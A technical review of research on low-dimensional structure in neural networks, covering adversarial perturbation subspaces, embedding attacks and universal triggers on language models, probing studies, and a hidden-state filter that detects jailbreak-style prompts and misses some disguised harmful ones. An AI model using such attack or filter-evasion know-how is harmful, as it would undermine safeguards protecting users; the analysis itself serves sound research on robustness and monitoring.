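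Suppose the gradients at three inputs are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Then JᵀJ/n has 0.76 and 0.24 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first eigenvector lies along the x axis, which accounts for 76% of the gradients' total squared length. Pushing the inputs left along this axis lowers f at all three.

The method resembles principal component analysis, except that it doesn't subtract the mean gradient. In this example, subtracting the mean would leave a variance of only 0.009 along x and 0.24 along y, so the first component would be the y axis. A push along y raises f at one input, lowers it at another and has no first-order effect at the third. For a linear classifier, all the gradients are identical, so subtracting the mean would leave only zeros. Dohmatob and colleagues subtract the mean in their description of the experiments but not in the appendix that describes the method.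 Their theorem still holds with the subtraction, but it is weaker because the eigenvalues no longer add up to 1.

To use this method on a language model, the researcher has to choose a single number for f, such as the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad", and decide which vectors to perturb. The gradient for all the embeddings in a 20-token prompt has 81,920 entries, and the number of entries changes with the length of the prompt. Perturbing only one fixed position keeps that number constant, but the resulting subspace may not work at other positions.

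### Why shared gradients give shared attacks

Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, and pick a fraction α below √s. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the share of inputs whose gradient has less than a fraction α of its length in the subspace is at most

q = (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

In the proof, p is the true share of such inputs. Each of them has less than α² of its gradient's squared length in the subspace, and the others can have up to all of it. The average s is therefore at most pα² + (1 − p), which rearranges to p ≤ q. If s is 0.9 and α is 0.5, then q is about 13%, so for at least about 87% of inputs, an attacker who stays inside the subspace can use half the gradient's length or more.

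To get from gradients to successful attacks, the theorem needs two assumptions about the model. One is that the gradient changes gradually, so that moving a distance r changes it by at most Kr, for some constant K. The other is that the gradient has length at least β for all but a share γ of inputs. Moving a distance ε against the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace then lowers f by at least

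αε‖∇f(x)‖ − Kε²/2,

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the gradient's length and the second term is the most that curvature can take back. If ε is no larger than αβ/K, the second term is at most half the first, and f falls by at least αε‖∇f(x)‖/2. This is enough to change the prediction if the input's margin, f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, is at most αε/2. The result is a lower bound:

share of positive inputs fooled ≥ share with margin at most αε/2 − q − γ.

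The attacker may choose a different perturbation for each input, as long as it stays in the subspace. Even if the subspace is a single line, the attacker can choose between its two directions. JᵀJ/n doesn't show which direction works for a given input, because gradients v and −v contribute equally to the matrix. If half the inputs had gradient v and half had −v, the first eigenvalue would be 1, but moving every input along v would take half of them away from the boundary. For a universal adversarial perturbation, a single vector that fools the model on many inputs, the gradients must also agree in sign.

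Feed-forward networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions satisfy the assumption that gradients change gradually. For ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, Dohmatob and colleagues prove a similar result if the gradient is almost constant around each input. Their experiments used small networks with 784 inputs, on simulated data and on pictures of handwritten 0s and 8s. The largest eigenvalue computed from 1,000 gradients was much larger than the others, and the share of inputs fooled by perturbing along its eigenvector alone rose rapidly as ε grew. They measured this share on separate test data, which is important because the leading eigenvectors fit the sample they were computed from better than they fit new inputs.

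### The average gradient outer product

Researchers who study how networks learn use almost the same matrix for a different purpose. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, work with the average gradient outer product,

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

G is the same as JᵀJ/n except that its gradients keep their original lengths. An input with a gradient of length 10 counts as much as 100 inputs with gradients of length 1, so a few inputs with large gradients can determine the leading eigenvectors of G. An attacker who wants to fool the model on as many inputs as possible is better off with JᵀJ/n, which normalises the gradients and so weights all inputs equally.

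*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains that each diagonal entry of G is the average squared gradient with respect to one input feature, so a large entry marks a feature that strongly affects the output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used these entries to check a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 91% accuracy. The large entries were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27, to slightly above chance.

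Recursive feature machines are also based on G. They start from a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples and can't learn on its own which features matter. The algorithm fits the kernel machine, computes G from its gradients, uses G to amplify the directions that the predictions depend on, and fits again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that neural networks learn features in a similar way. On 121 classification tasks, they compared G with WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, and found a median correlation above 0.85. The networks were fully connected, so this doesn't establish the same relation for transformers.

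*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses recursive feature machines as probes and takes the leading eigenvectors of G as directions for concepts. Unlike a linear probe, such a probe can find several directions at once and handle concepts that depend on them non-linearly. The same calculation is used elsewhere to find attack directions, but these need not coincide with the discriminative directions found by probes, because f is different in the two cases. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the top eigenvectors of G as the input directions that most influence a predictor's output. When the predictor is a probe, these directions influence the probe's output but may have no effect on the language model. To find attack directions, f has to be an output of the model under attack.

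*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) also finds the eigenvectors of an uncentred gradient matrix, in this case for a language model, but it builds the matrix from the changes that a defensive training method makes to each sample's gradient. The leading eigenvectors are therefore the directions in which the defence changes the gradients most, which may differ greatly from the directions an attacker would prefer.

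### A bound from the number of classes

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations must be low-dimensional because classifiers have few classes. Consider a classifier with C classes and d input dimensions that assigns an input x to class y. Let D(x) be its Jacobian, the C × d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the C class scores. Suppose k is the runner-up class, w is row k minus row y, and m is the gap between the two scores. To first order, a perturbation δ closes the gap if w · δ ≥ m. The shortest δ that does so is

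δ* = m w/‖w‖²,

which is a multiple of w and therefore a combination of two rows of D(x). All the rows together span at most C dimensions. An image classifier with 10 classes and 150,000 inputs would thus have its best perturbations in a subspace of at most 10 dimensions. (C − 1 is enough, as with Fisher's discriminant, because w is a difference between rows.)

The algebra is right, but the bound applies to one input at a time. Any single vector lies in a one-dimensional subspace, so showing that δ* lies in a C-dimensional one is uninformative. At another input the Jacobian has different rows, which may span a different subspace. A two-class network has just one relevant direction at each input, but 1,000 inputs could have 1,000 independent directions. Iterative attacks raise the same problem even for a single input, because the Jacobian changes as the attack proceeds. With 10 classes and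 40 steps, the steps could span up to 360 dimensions. Whether the subspaces at different inputs overlap has to be measured, using the eigenvalues of JᵀJ/n, because the number of classes doesn't determine it.

The argument also depends on measuring perturbations by ordinary length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision under other measures of size. If each entry of the perturbation is limited separately, as in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the best perturbation follows the signs of w's entries instead of w itself. For w = (3, 1), it points along (1, 1), which is not a multiple of w. In many dimensions, if the entries of w are roughly normally distributed, the sign vector has a cosine of about 0.8 with w, so about 36% of its squared length lies outside the direction that the bound allows.

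The bound doesn't restrict perturbations in next-token prediction. The classes are the tokens, so C is 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, while an embedding has only 4,096 dimensions. If an attacker perturbs all the embeddings in a 20-token prompt, which together have 81,920 dimensions, the Jacobian has rank at most 4,096, because the model computes every logit from one final vector of 4,096 numbers. But a single embedding also has 4,096 dimensions, so this limit doesn't imply any concentration within the embedding space.

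Liu and colleagues also report experiments on image classifiers, but there they use "rank" in a different sense. They treated each colour channel of an image as a grid of numbers and compared its singular values, which measure how much of the grid simple patterns can account for, before and after an attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero. When they rebuilt perturbations from only the top 20% of singular values, the median length was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. These results show that each perturbation is a fairly simple pattern of pixels, but not that the perturbations of different images share a subspace, because simple grids can together span the whole of pixel space. For example, a grid with a single non-zero pixel has rank one, and a set of such grids, one for each pixel, spans the whole space.

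Their attack on models whose weights are hidden is better evidence of sharing. They computed gradients on a different model with different images, trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) on them, and searched only among perturbations the autoencoder could produce. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, this reduced the median perturbation size of one existing attack from 1.63 to 1.07, so gradients from one model evidently helped to attack another. But the autoencoder is non-linear, so its outputs don't strictly form a subspace, and the comparison was with a search through the full space.

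### What a random subspace can do

Attacks confined to a random subspace often succeed, so an attack's success inside a particular small subspace is weaker evidence than it seems that the model's weaknesses are concentrated there.

Take a linear classifier with weight vector w, so that the gradient is w everywhere. Inside a subspace with projection P, the best direction is Pw, and an attack along it needs a perturbation longer by a factor of ‖w‖/‖Pw‖ than an unrestricted attack. A random k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions captures on average k/d of w's squared length, or about √(k/d) of its length. With d = 4,096 and k = 41, which is 1% of the dimensions,

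√(41/4,096) ≈ 0.10,

so the perturbation has to be about ten times as long. The attacker gives up 99% of the dimensions and can still change the prediction.

This factor varies little from one random subspace to another. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the captured fraction is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2). With t = 0.05, a subspace has about a 99% chance of capturing at least 0.05 of the length, so a perturbation 20 times as long is nearly always enough.

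Whether a perturbation is still small after a tenfold increase depends on the length of the input. Dohmatob and colleagues note that an input with d dimensions typically has a length of order √d, while margins are typically of order 1. With the constants set to 1, an input of 4,096 dimensions has length 64. An unrestricted attack on it needs a perturbation of length 1, and an attack in a random 41-dimensional subspace needs one of length 10, or about 16% of the input's length. They also cite an attack on image classifiers that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of roughly 150,000 and succeeded more than 98% of the time. The square root of that ratio is about 0.1, as it is for 41 dimensions out of 4,096.

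A curved classifier is harder to attack. In the theorem for smooth models, the largest margin at which an attack is guaranteed to succeed scales with α², so reducing α from 1 to 0.1 makes that margin 100 times smaller. An attack restricted to a random subspace needs a larger perturbation, and the gradient at the starting point becomes less accurate with distance. The linear calculation is therefore optimistic about attacks in random subspaces, though the image attack shows that they can work in practice.

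To establish concentration, an experiment has to compare the chosen subspace with random ones of the same dimension. If 41 chosen directions capture 90% of the gradient's length, a perturbation confined to them has to be only 1.1 times as long as an unrestricted one, instead of the ten times required with random directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) makes this comparison for a network with 784 inputs. Removing a chosen seven-dimensional subspace from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing a random one eliminated almost none. The effect is strongly concentrated, since seven random dimensions hold on average only 0.9% of a vector's squared length. The paper calls for wider tests, including on datasets where the network's ordinary accuracy isn't already near its ceiling.

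Removing those seven directions would still leave the network vulnerable. In the linear approximation, if two thirds of the effect of a perturbation along the gradient comes from the subspace, the gradient's component outside the subspace is √(1/3), or 58%, as long as the full gradient. An attacker who avoids the subspace therefore needs a perturbation only about 1.7 times as long for the same effect.

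### Early measurements in language models

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a language model's output an attacker can control by altering its embeddings. He took a context of random tokens and a target sequence of random tokens, and added a perturbation to the embeddings at the start of the context. Three hundred steps of gradient descent adjusted the perturbation until the model's top prediction at every step was the next target token, or until the steps ran out. Fort then recorded the target length t at which half of the attacks succeeded, and found that it roughly follows

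t = κfa/n.

Here a is the number of embeddings the attacker controls, f is the fraction of their dimensions that the attacker may change, and n is the number of contexts, each with its own target, in which the same perturbation must work. The constant κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can determine by fully controlling one embedding.

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens controlled per embedding (κ) | Dimensions per token |
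|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |

In Pythia-1.4B, one altered embedding could determine about 128 tokens exactly. Fort explains this result by counting dimensions. Each dimension was a 16-bit number, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 also takes about 16 bits, so one dimension could in principle determine one token. In practice, the Pythia models needed 15 to 24 dimensions per token. The number of tokens that one altered embedding can determine, κ, doesn't depend only on the number of dimensions. It ranges from 43 to 128 among the three models with 2,048 dimensions, and it is lower for the largest Pythia model than for the next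 largest.

Fort randomly chose which embedding dimensions the attacker could change. With one eighth of them, or 256 in Pythia-1.4B, the attacker could still control about one eighth as many tokens. This is evidence that control is spread over the embedding space, because if it depended on a few special coordinates, most random selections would have missed them. A few special directions that each mix many coordinates would be harder to rule out this way. Making one perturbation work on eight contexts divides the target length by eight, as though each context used up its own share of the dimensions. A perturbation can therefore work on several inputs because it has enough dimensions for all of them, even if no single direction affects them all.

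However, these perturbations aren't small in the usual sense, because Fort's loss measures only how well the model reproduces the target and doesn't penalize the perturbation's length. The scaling law therefore describes how many dimensions an attacker needs to dictate text, which is much harder than changing a single decision. It doesn't show how many directions small perturbations use. Replacing tokens was far less effective than altering the embeddings directly. On Pythia-70M, the attacker had to replace about 8 tokens to control one output token, whereas directly altering 1/24 of an embedding was enough.

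In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) trained sentiment classifiers on word vectors of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,100 dimensions. The classifiers were LSTMs, a type of network that was common before transformers. An attack replaced important words with synonyms until the classifier's output changed. On film reviews, the attacks reduced the targeted classifier's accuracy from above 90% to between 22% and 33%. Classifiers with embeddings of other sizes were between 68% and 86% accurate on the same altered reviews.

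They conclude that an attack works well only on a model with the same embedding dimension. But they tested only one classifier of each size, so the difference may come from switching classifiers rather than from changing the size. The attack stops as soon as the classifier it targets gives the wrong answer, which leaves the altered text only just across that classifier's decision boundary. A separately trained classifier of the same size might have classified the text correctly as often as one of a different size. Larger embeddings also didn't make the classifiers clearly more vulnerable. On film reviews, accuracy under attack was 26% at 100 dimensions and 28% at 1,100, and on tweets it rose from 56% to 65%.

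Universal triggers are short, often nonsensical token sequences that change a model's behaviour on almost any input. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) looked for the geometry behind these triggers in an early study of GPT-2, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They first showed that a five-token trigger lowered the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, from 89% to 2% on positive reviews. They then examined a trigger that makes GPT-2 produce racist text, and proposed that its vector lies in the same region as the text it was optimised to produce.

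To test this, Subhash and colleagues averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over each sentence and reduced the averages from 768 dimensions to three with UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The trigger and three variants of it landed near the target text and other racist text, away from unrelated sentences. The pattern persisted with up to 250 dimensions, under several distance measures. They had also tried principal components and another method, and presented UMAP because it gave the most useful picture.

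The trigger contained a word for a racial group, so some similarity to racist text is expected regardless of why the attack works. Two other triggers, about vaccination and the flat Earth, lay close to text on both sides of their topics, which suggests that the vectors reflected the topic more than the harmful content. UMAP's coordinates also aren't directions in the original space, so even a tight cluster doesn't show how many dimensions the adversarial subspace has. Measuring that would require the model's gradients on many prompts, the eigenvalues of JᵀJ/n, and a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

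## How much class information a few directions hold

A sufficiency test keeps k directions, discards the rest of each vector and measures how well a new probe classifies words from what remains. If the probe labels 90% of words correctly from ten directions, the model may encode grammar in a few directions, the probe may have memorised the words, or the classes may lie so far apart that almost any ten directions would separate them. Ruling out each explanation takes a separate comparison, and most studies include only one or two.

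### What to compare the accuracy with

Researchers usually measure how much class information a few directions hold by comparing them with a probe trained on the full vector. This works only if there are enough examples to train the full probe properly. *Beyond Fixed Directions* found that one direction matched a 1,024-dimensional probe to four decimal places in both accuracy and AUROC (the chance that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other). But it used only 400 examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the full probe can fit noise in its training data and do worse on new examples than the vectors allow, so the single direction may have matched a poorly trained probe. The paper limits its claim to these 400 examples.

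A random subspace of the same dimension is as useful a control here as it is for attacks. It keeps about √(k/d) of the gap between two classes, just as it does of a gradient's length, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) proves a scaling rule of this kind for classification margins. Suppose the vectors in each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the class means are 4 apart, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time. In 41 random dimensions out of 4,096, the gap shrinks to about 0.4 and accuracy falls to 58%. If the means are 40 apart, the gap in the random subspace is still about 4, so accuracy there is 97.7%. Reaching 97.7% with 41 chosen directions would therefore be strong evidence that they hold more class information than random ones if the means were 4 apart, but not if they were 40 apart, because random directions would do as well.

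*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports this control for single directions in six models. Trained directions distinguished test prompts from ordinary user chats with an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 in all ten repetitions, at every layer. An average of 0.5 alone would be uninformative, because a random direction is equally likely to point either way, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

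Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, applies it wherever the word occurs, and trains the same probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, a researcher can't tell whether the probe used the structure of interest or something spurious.

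Shuffling the labels of individual examples would be a weaker test. No probe could then score above chance on new text, so the test would not detect a probe that memorises words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks can be trivial. A lookup table solves them with no learned parameters, by returning the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Its accuracy is

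1 − (share of new words) × (error rate of always guessing the most common label).

If 5% of the words in the test text are new and guessing the most common label for them is right 15% of the time, the lookup table is about 96% accurate. A stricter test is to hold out words, training the probe on some and testing it only on others, where the lookup table would be 15% accurate.

### Parts of speech in ELMo and BERT

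Hernandez and Andreas (2021) used two of these controls, the full-space probe and arbitrary labels, and added a version of BERT with random, untrained weights. They tested on held-out text but not on held-out words, and they report no results for random subspaces. The ranges below cover three layers of ELMo and five of BERT. Each count is the smallest number of dimensions that gave accuracy within five percentage points of the best for that layer and task.

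| Task | Dimensions, real labels | Accuracy | Dimensions, arbitrary labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 4–10 | 81–93% | 26–256 | 68–95% |
| Type of grammatical relation (45 labels) | 3–6 | 83–93% | 24–512 | 20–55% |
| Which word another depends on | 11–21 | 37–84% | 7–23 | 65–82% |

The part-of-speech result shows real compression, because 4 to 10 dimensions is far below the limit of 44. The same layers needed 26 to 256 dimensions for arbitrary tags, so the low number isn't a general property of the vectors. Training matters too, since the first layer of untrained BERT needed 14 dimensions and was still less accurate than the same layer of trained BERT, which needed 5.

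The tags are nearly linearly separable in these subspaces. Hernandez and Andreas first used a small neural network as the probe, then repeated the test with a linear probe of the same rank. The linear probe's accuracy was within about one point of the neural network's in every layer. On the third task, the linear probe was up to ten points worse.

The third task is also the weakest evidence for compression. In every BERT layer, its control, which has only three labels, needed fewer dimensions than the real task. The counts for arbitrary labels also need careful interpretation, because each is relative to that task's own best accuracy. In BERT's last layer, the control for grammatical relations needed 24 dimensions but reached only 20% accuracy, and adding more dimensions improved it little.

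The part-of-speech subspace often contains smaller ones. Hernandez and Andreas first found a subspace sufficient for a group of tags, such as all verb tags, and projected the vectors onto it. They then searched within it for a subspace that separated a smaller group, such as present-tense verbs. In many layers, the subspaces for nouns and verbs had about half as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace that contained them. In three of the five BERT layers, though, they found no low-dimensional subspace for nouns inside the larger one.

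A few directions can involve many neurons, which are the individual coordinates of a vector. When Hernandez and Andreas removed coordinates from BERT's vectors, they had to keep about 512 of 768 to preserve accuracy on parts of speech. For grammatical relations, accuracy began to fall almost immediately. Their search removed the least harmful coordinate at each step, so it may have missed a smaller set that would have worked.

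### Eight coordinates of a text embedding

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) later got a very different result for coordinates when they studied whole texts in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*. The models they studied take a text and an instruction describing the task, and produce a single vector. Several are language models adapted for this purpose. Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept the first d coordinates of each vector, trained a logistic regression on them and tested it on separate texts. The five classification tasks included the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments.

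Two of the models lost very little accuracy with only 8 of their 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. One of them, gte-Qwen2, scored 76.34 with only two coordinates, slightly more than the 75.69 that E5-large, an older and smaller model, scored with all 1,024.

Randomly chosen coordinates worked about as well as the first ones, and using principal components instead didn't change the overall pattern. If the vectors varied equally in all directions, 8 random coordinates out of 4,096 would keep only about 4% of the gap between classes, and accuracy would normally drop sharply. The result makes more sense if the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, because vectors that lie exactly in an eight-dimensional subspace can usually be reconstructed from any eight of their coordinates. The class information would then be easy to recover from a small sample of coordinates, and no particular sample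 would be special.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, even if they lie on a curved surface. The estimate compares each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On 10,000 Wikipedia texts, vectors from the three largest models had intrinsic dimensions of 22 to 37 with instructions for classification and 32 to 81 with instructions for search queries. The instruction evidently changes how much of the variation among texts the vectors preserve. Vectors produced for classification have lost some of the information that a general-purpose representation would keep, so this is only indirect evidence about a language model's ordinary hidden states.

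The contrast with BERT's 512 coordinates comes partly from the method. Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained a new classifier for each set of coordinates, while Hernandez and Andreas kept the old probe and zeroed its inputs, so it couldn't learn to use whatever copies of the information remained. Most of the text tasks also have far fewer than 45 classes.

### Six scientific topics in 11 models

Saglam and colleagues tested whether topics are linearly separable in ordinary hidden states. They took up to 20,000 abstracts from each of six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics) and ran them through 11 models, from GPT-2 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In every layer, they recorded the vector at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the hyperplane with the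 widest gap between two classes. They counted a pair as separable if the hyperplane put every abstract on the correct side.

In the best layers of Mistral-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, all 15 pairs were separable. In the smallest GPT-2, none were, though average accuracy was still 96.7%. Computer science and electrical engineering were the hardest pair to separate.

These classifiers used the full vector, so they don't test whether a few directions are sufficient. Saglam and colleagues also don't describe testing the classifiers on held-out abstracts or comparing them with ones that used arbitrary labels or random subspaces. Without held-out data, some of the separation could be memorisation, which gets easier with more dimensions. Random labels are usually separable if there are fewer than about two points per dimension. Every pair has at least six abstracts per dimension, even in the largest model,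 so memorisation alone can't explain the result.

The number of separable topic pairs rises with the number of dimensions: 0 at 768 and 1,024, 5 at 1,280, 8 at 1,600, 13 at 2,304, 14 at 3,072 and 3,584, 14 or 15 in the three models with 4,096, and 15 at 5,120. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to larger spaces capturing complex meaning better. But the hyperplanes for the smallest GPT-2 misclassified only about 1,200 abstracts per pair, and a few thousand extra dimensions could let a hyperplane classify many of these correctly even if the model represented the topics no better. That could explain the last few percentage points of accuracy. Testing the same hyperplanes on new abstracts would distinguish between the two explanations.

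The claim of low dimensionality comes from a separate calculation. Saglam and colleagues counted the principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance within each field's abstracts. The count was often less than 10% of the model's dimensions; for Llama-3.1-8B, 10% is about 410 directions. It shows how many directions physics abstracts, for example, vary along, but not how many distinguish physics from biology. A linear classifier needs only one direction to distinguish any two fields.

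High-variance directions may not contain the class information. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), probes on the full vector identified which of ten languages a word came from with at least 96% accuracy in every layer. But in the middle layers of several models, probes on the components with 98% of the variance had close to chance accuracy. Saglam and colleagues also found that some low-variance components distinguished subfields of physics.

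To check whether the classifiers relied on technical vocabulary, they masked English words below a frequency threshold and gradually raised the threshold. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at 10%. The other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50–60%, after which the text could have come from almost any technical field. They conclude that topic information is spread over implicit cues such as phrasing and sentence structure.

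Some of those cues may have little to do with meaning. Length could be one, because masking leaves it roughly unchanged and the median mathematics abstract has 141 tokens, compared with 245 in biology. Saglam and colleagues also point out that masking based on general word frequency may leave words like "genome" unmasked because they are common enough in English, even though they reveal the field.

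In another test, chat models received the same questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The two versions were separable more often than the scientific topics were. This distinction is much easier than one between topics, because every prompt with the instruction contained the same extra sentence of about 15 tokens.

### A safety filter that reads hidden states

Saglam and colleagues then trained a six-layer neural network to detect harmful requests from the final-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version. The network sorts prompts into four classes, based on whether the intent is harmful and whether the request is direct or disguised in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training). A jailbreak-style prompt can be harmless, for example if it puts an innocent question inside an elaborate story.

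The filter classified 94.06% of 4,210 test prompts correctly. The paper's introduction gives 96.7%, which doesn't match its table of predictions. The filter made no mistakes on the 2,000 direct prompts. Of its 250 errors, 218 mixed up harmful and harmless disguised prompts. It labelled 163 of the 2,000 harmful ones as harmless and 55 of the 210 harmless ones as harmful. When it labelled a prompt as disguised but harmless, it was right slightly less than half the time, partly because the test set had almost ten times as many harmful disguised prompts as harmless ones.

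Overall, the filter cut harmful responses by more than half. On disguised attacks, it outperformed Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The filter has 13.9 million parameters, compared with Llama Guard 3's 8 billion. It can be so small because the main model has already processed the prompt.

Like the topic experiment, this result does not show that a few directions are enough. The filter reads all 4,096 numbers and can combine them non-linearly, so its accuracy shows only that the information is present. The filter distinguished direct from disguised prompts with 99.24% accuracy, but a rule based on length, with no information about intent, would also separate many of them. In the training data, the median length is 14 tokens for direct harmless prompts and 19 for direct harmful ones, compared with 140 and 165 for their disguised counterparts. All the training prompts came from one dataset,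 whose creators generated them with a few language models, and Saglam and colleagues say that the filter needs testing on other kinds of attack.

### Many scales, about three factors

Showing that many different features share a few dimensions requires a different study design. Two studies of word associations provide the most direct evidence, using a questionnaire method from the 1950s called the semantic differential. Respondents rate words on scales such as kind–cruel, soft–hard and fast–slow. Ratings on different scales are so strongly correlated that three factors capture most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

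Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the static embeddings in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters have a similar structure. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of antonyms, computed the difference between the embeddings in each pair, scaled the differences to length one and averaged them to get a direction. They then measured the cosine similarity of 301 words with each of the 28 directions and found the principal components of the resulting 301-by-28 table.

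The word positions correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. This agreement can't come from overfitting, because the researchers hadn't fitted the directions to the ratings. The relations between scales matched even better, with the correlations between pairs of scales in the embedding table correlating at 0.82 with those in the survey.

The first three components covered 40–55% of the variance in the table. Kozlowski and colleagues compare this with perfectly unrelated scales, where each of the 28 components would cover 3.6% and three would cover 11%. That baseline is a little too low, because with only 301 words, chance correlations between unrelated scales would raise the figure for the first three to about 17%. The scales still overlap far more than chance would produce, but the three components would reproduce a typical scale with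 a correlation of only about 0.6 to 0.7. A classifier limited to them would lose much of what distinguishes "kind" from "beautiful", for example.

The components also only partly match the human factors. The first clearly corresponds to good versus bad, and the third roughly to activity. The second runs from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", which the researchers describe as vibrancy rather than potency.

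Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the study on hidden states, with 360 words and 32 scales. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, and averaged the vectors over the tokens of four prompts about each word. The first three components of the table of word positions explained more than 70% of the variance.

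This figure overstates how close the directions are to a three-dimensional subspace, because it also depends on how the words vary. For example, the directions (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95) are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.09. But if words have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the other two, their positions on the two directions have a correlation of 0.91, so the scales look nearly interchangeable for these words.

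Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore also applied principal component analysis to the 32 direction vectors, without the words. The first three components covered just over 45% of the variance in the 3B model and just over 33% in the 70B model, compared with about 9% if the directions were all perpendicular. The subspace spanned by these three components closely resembled the one from the survey, although only the first component matched well individually. Results for two Qwen models were similar.

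Neither study classified words from the three components alone, so the evidence is about overlap between features, not whether the three components are enough to classify words. Psychologists chose the scales to cover connotation, and human ratings on them were already known to overlap. Other features, such as grammar, topic and a word's position in a sentence, could occupy many other dimensions.

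Related features can share even fewer dimensions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for different kinds of harmful content and found that, in all but one layer of its main model, a single component explained 95% of the variance among the probes' weight vectors. Because the probes all target kinds of harm, this overlap is less surprising than the overlap between "soft" and "kind".

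### Why the counts don't compare

Most of the differences between the published counts could come from what the researchers counted just as easily as from some kinds of information being many times more compact than others.

| Study | Vectors | Classes or scales | What the number measures | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Andreas | One word, several layers | 45 tags | Dimensions for accuracy within 5 points of the best | 4–10 |
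| Tsukagoshi and Sasano | Whole text, after an instruction | Five classification tasks | Coordinates kept with little loss, in two models | 8 |
| Saglam and colleagues | Last token, every layer | None (one field at a time) | Components for 90% of variance | Often under 10% of dimensions |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Static embeddings | 28 scales | Components chosen for analysis, covering 40–55% | 3 |
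| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Hidden states, one layer per model | 32 scales | Components chosen for analysis, covering 33% to over 70% | 3 |

The 3 in the last two rows is the number of components the researchers chose to examine, based on earlier work on human ratings. The 90% variance threshold that Saglam and colleagues used would have given a higher number. The few directions for toxicity in *Projecting Out the Malice* and the low-dimensional subspace from which Paris and Finn predicted brain activity are based on other criteria.

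The number of dimensions needed to come within five points of a probe's maximum accuracy also depends on the layer. For part of speech in BERT, it rises from 4 in the static embeddings to 10 in the last layer. A static embedding reflects only the word's usual grammatical role, so the probe needs few dimensions to approach its maximum of about 81%. Contextual vectors support higher accuracy, and coming within five points of a higher maximum can take more dimensions. A larger count may therefore mean that the layer contains more information about the classes, rather than that it stores the same information less efficiently.

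More classes generally need more dimensions. A linear probe with seven classes uses at most six directions, as *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes about its own probes. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) varied the number of dimensions by replacing the hidden states of Llama 2 70B with approximations of rank 1, 2 or 5. Rank 1 preserved performance on some two-class tasks, but ranks 1 and 2 both lowered accuracy at every layer on a six-class task.

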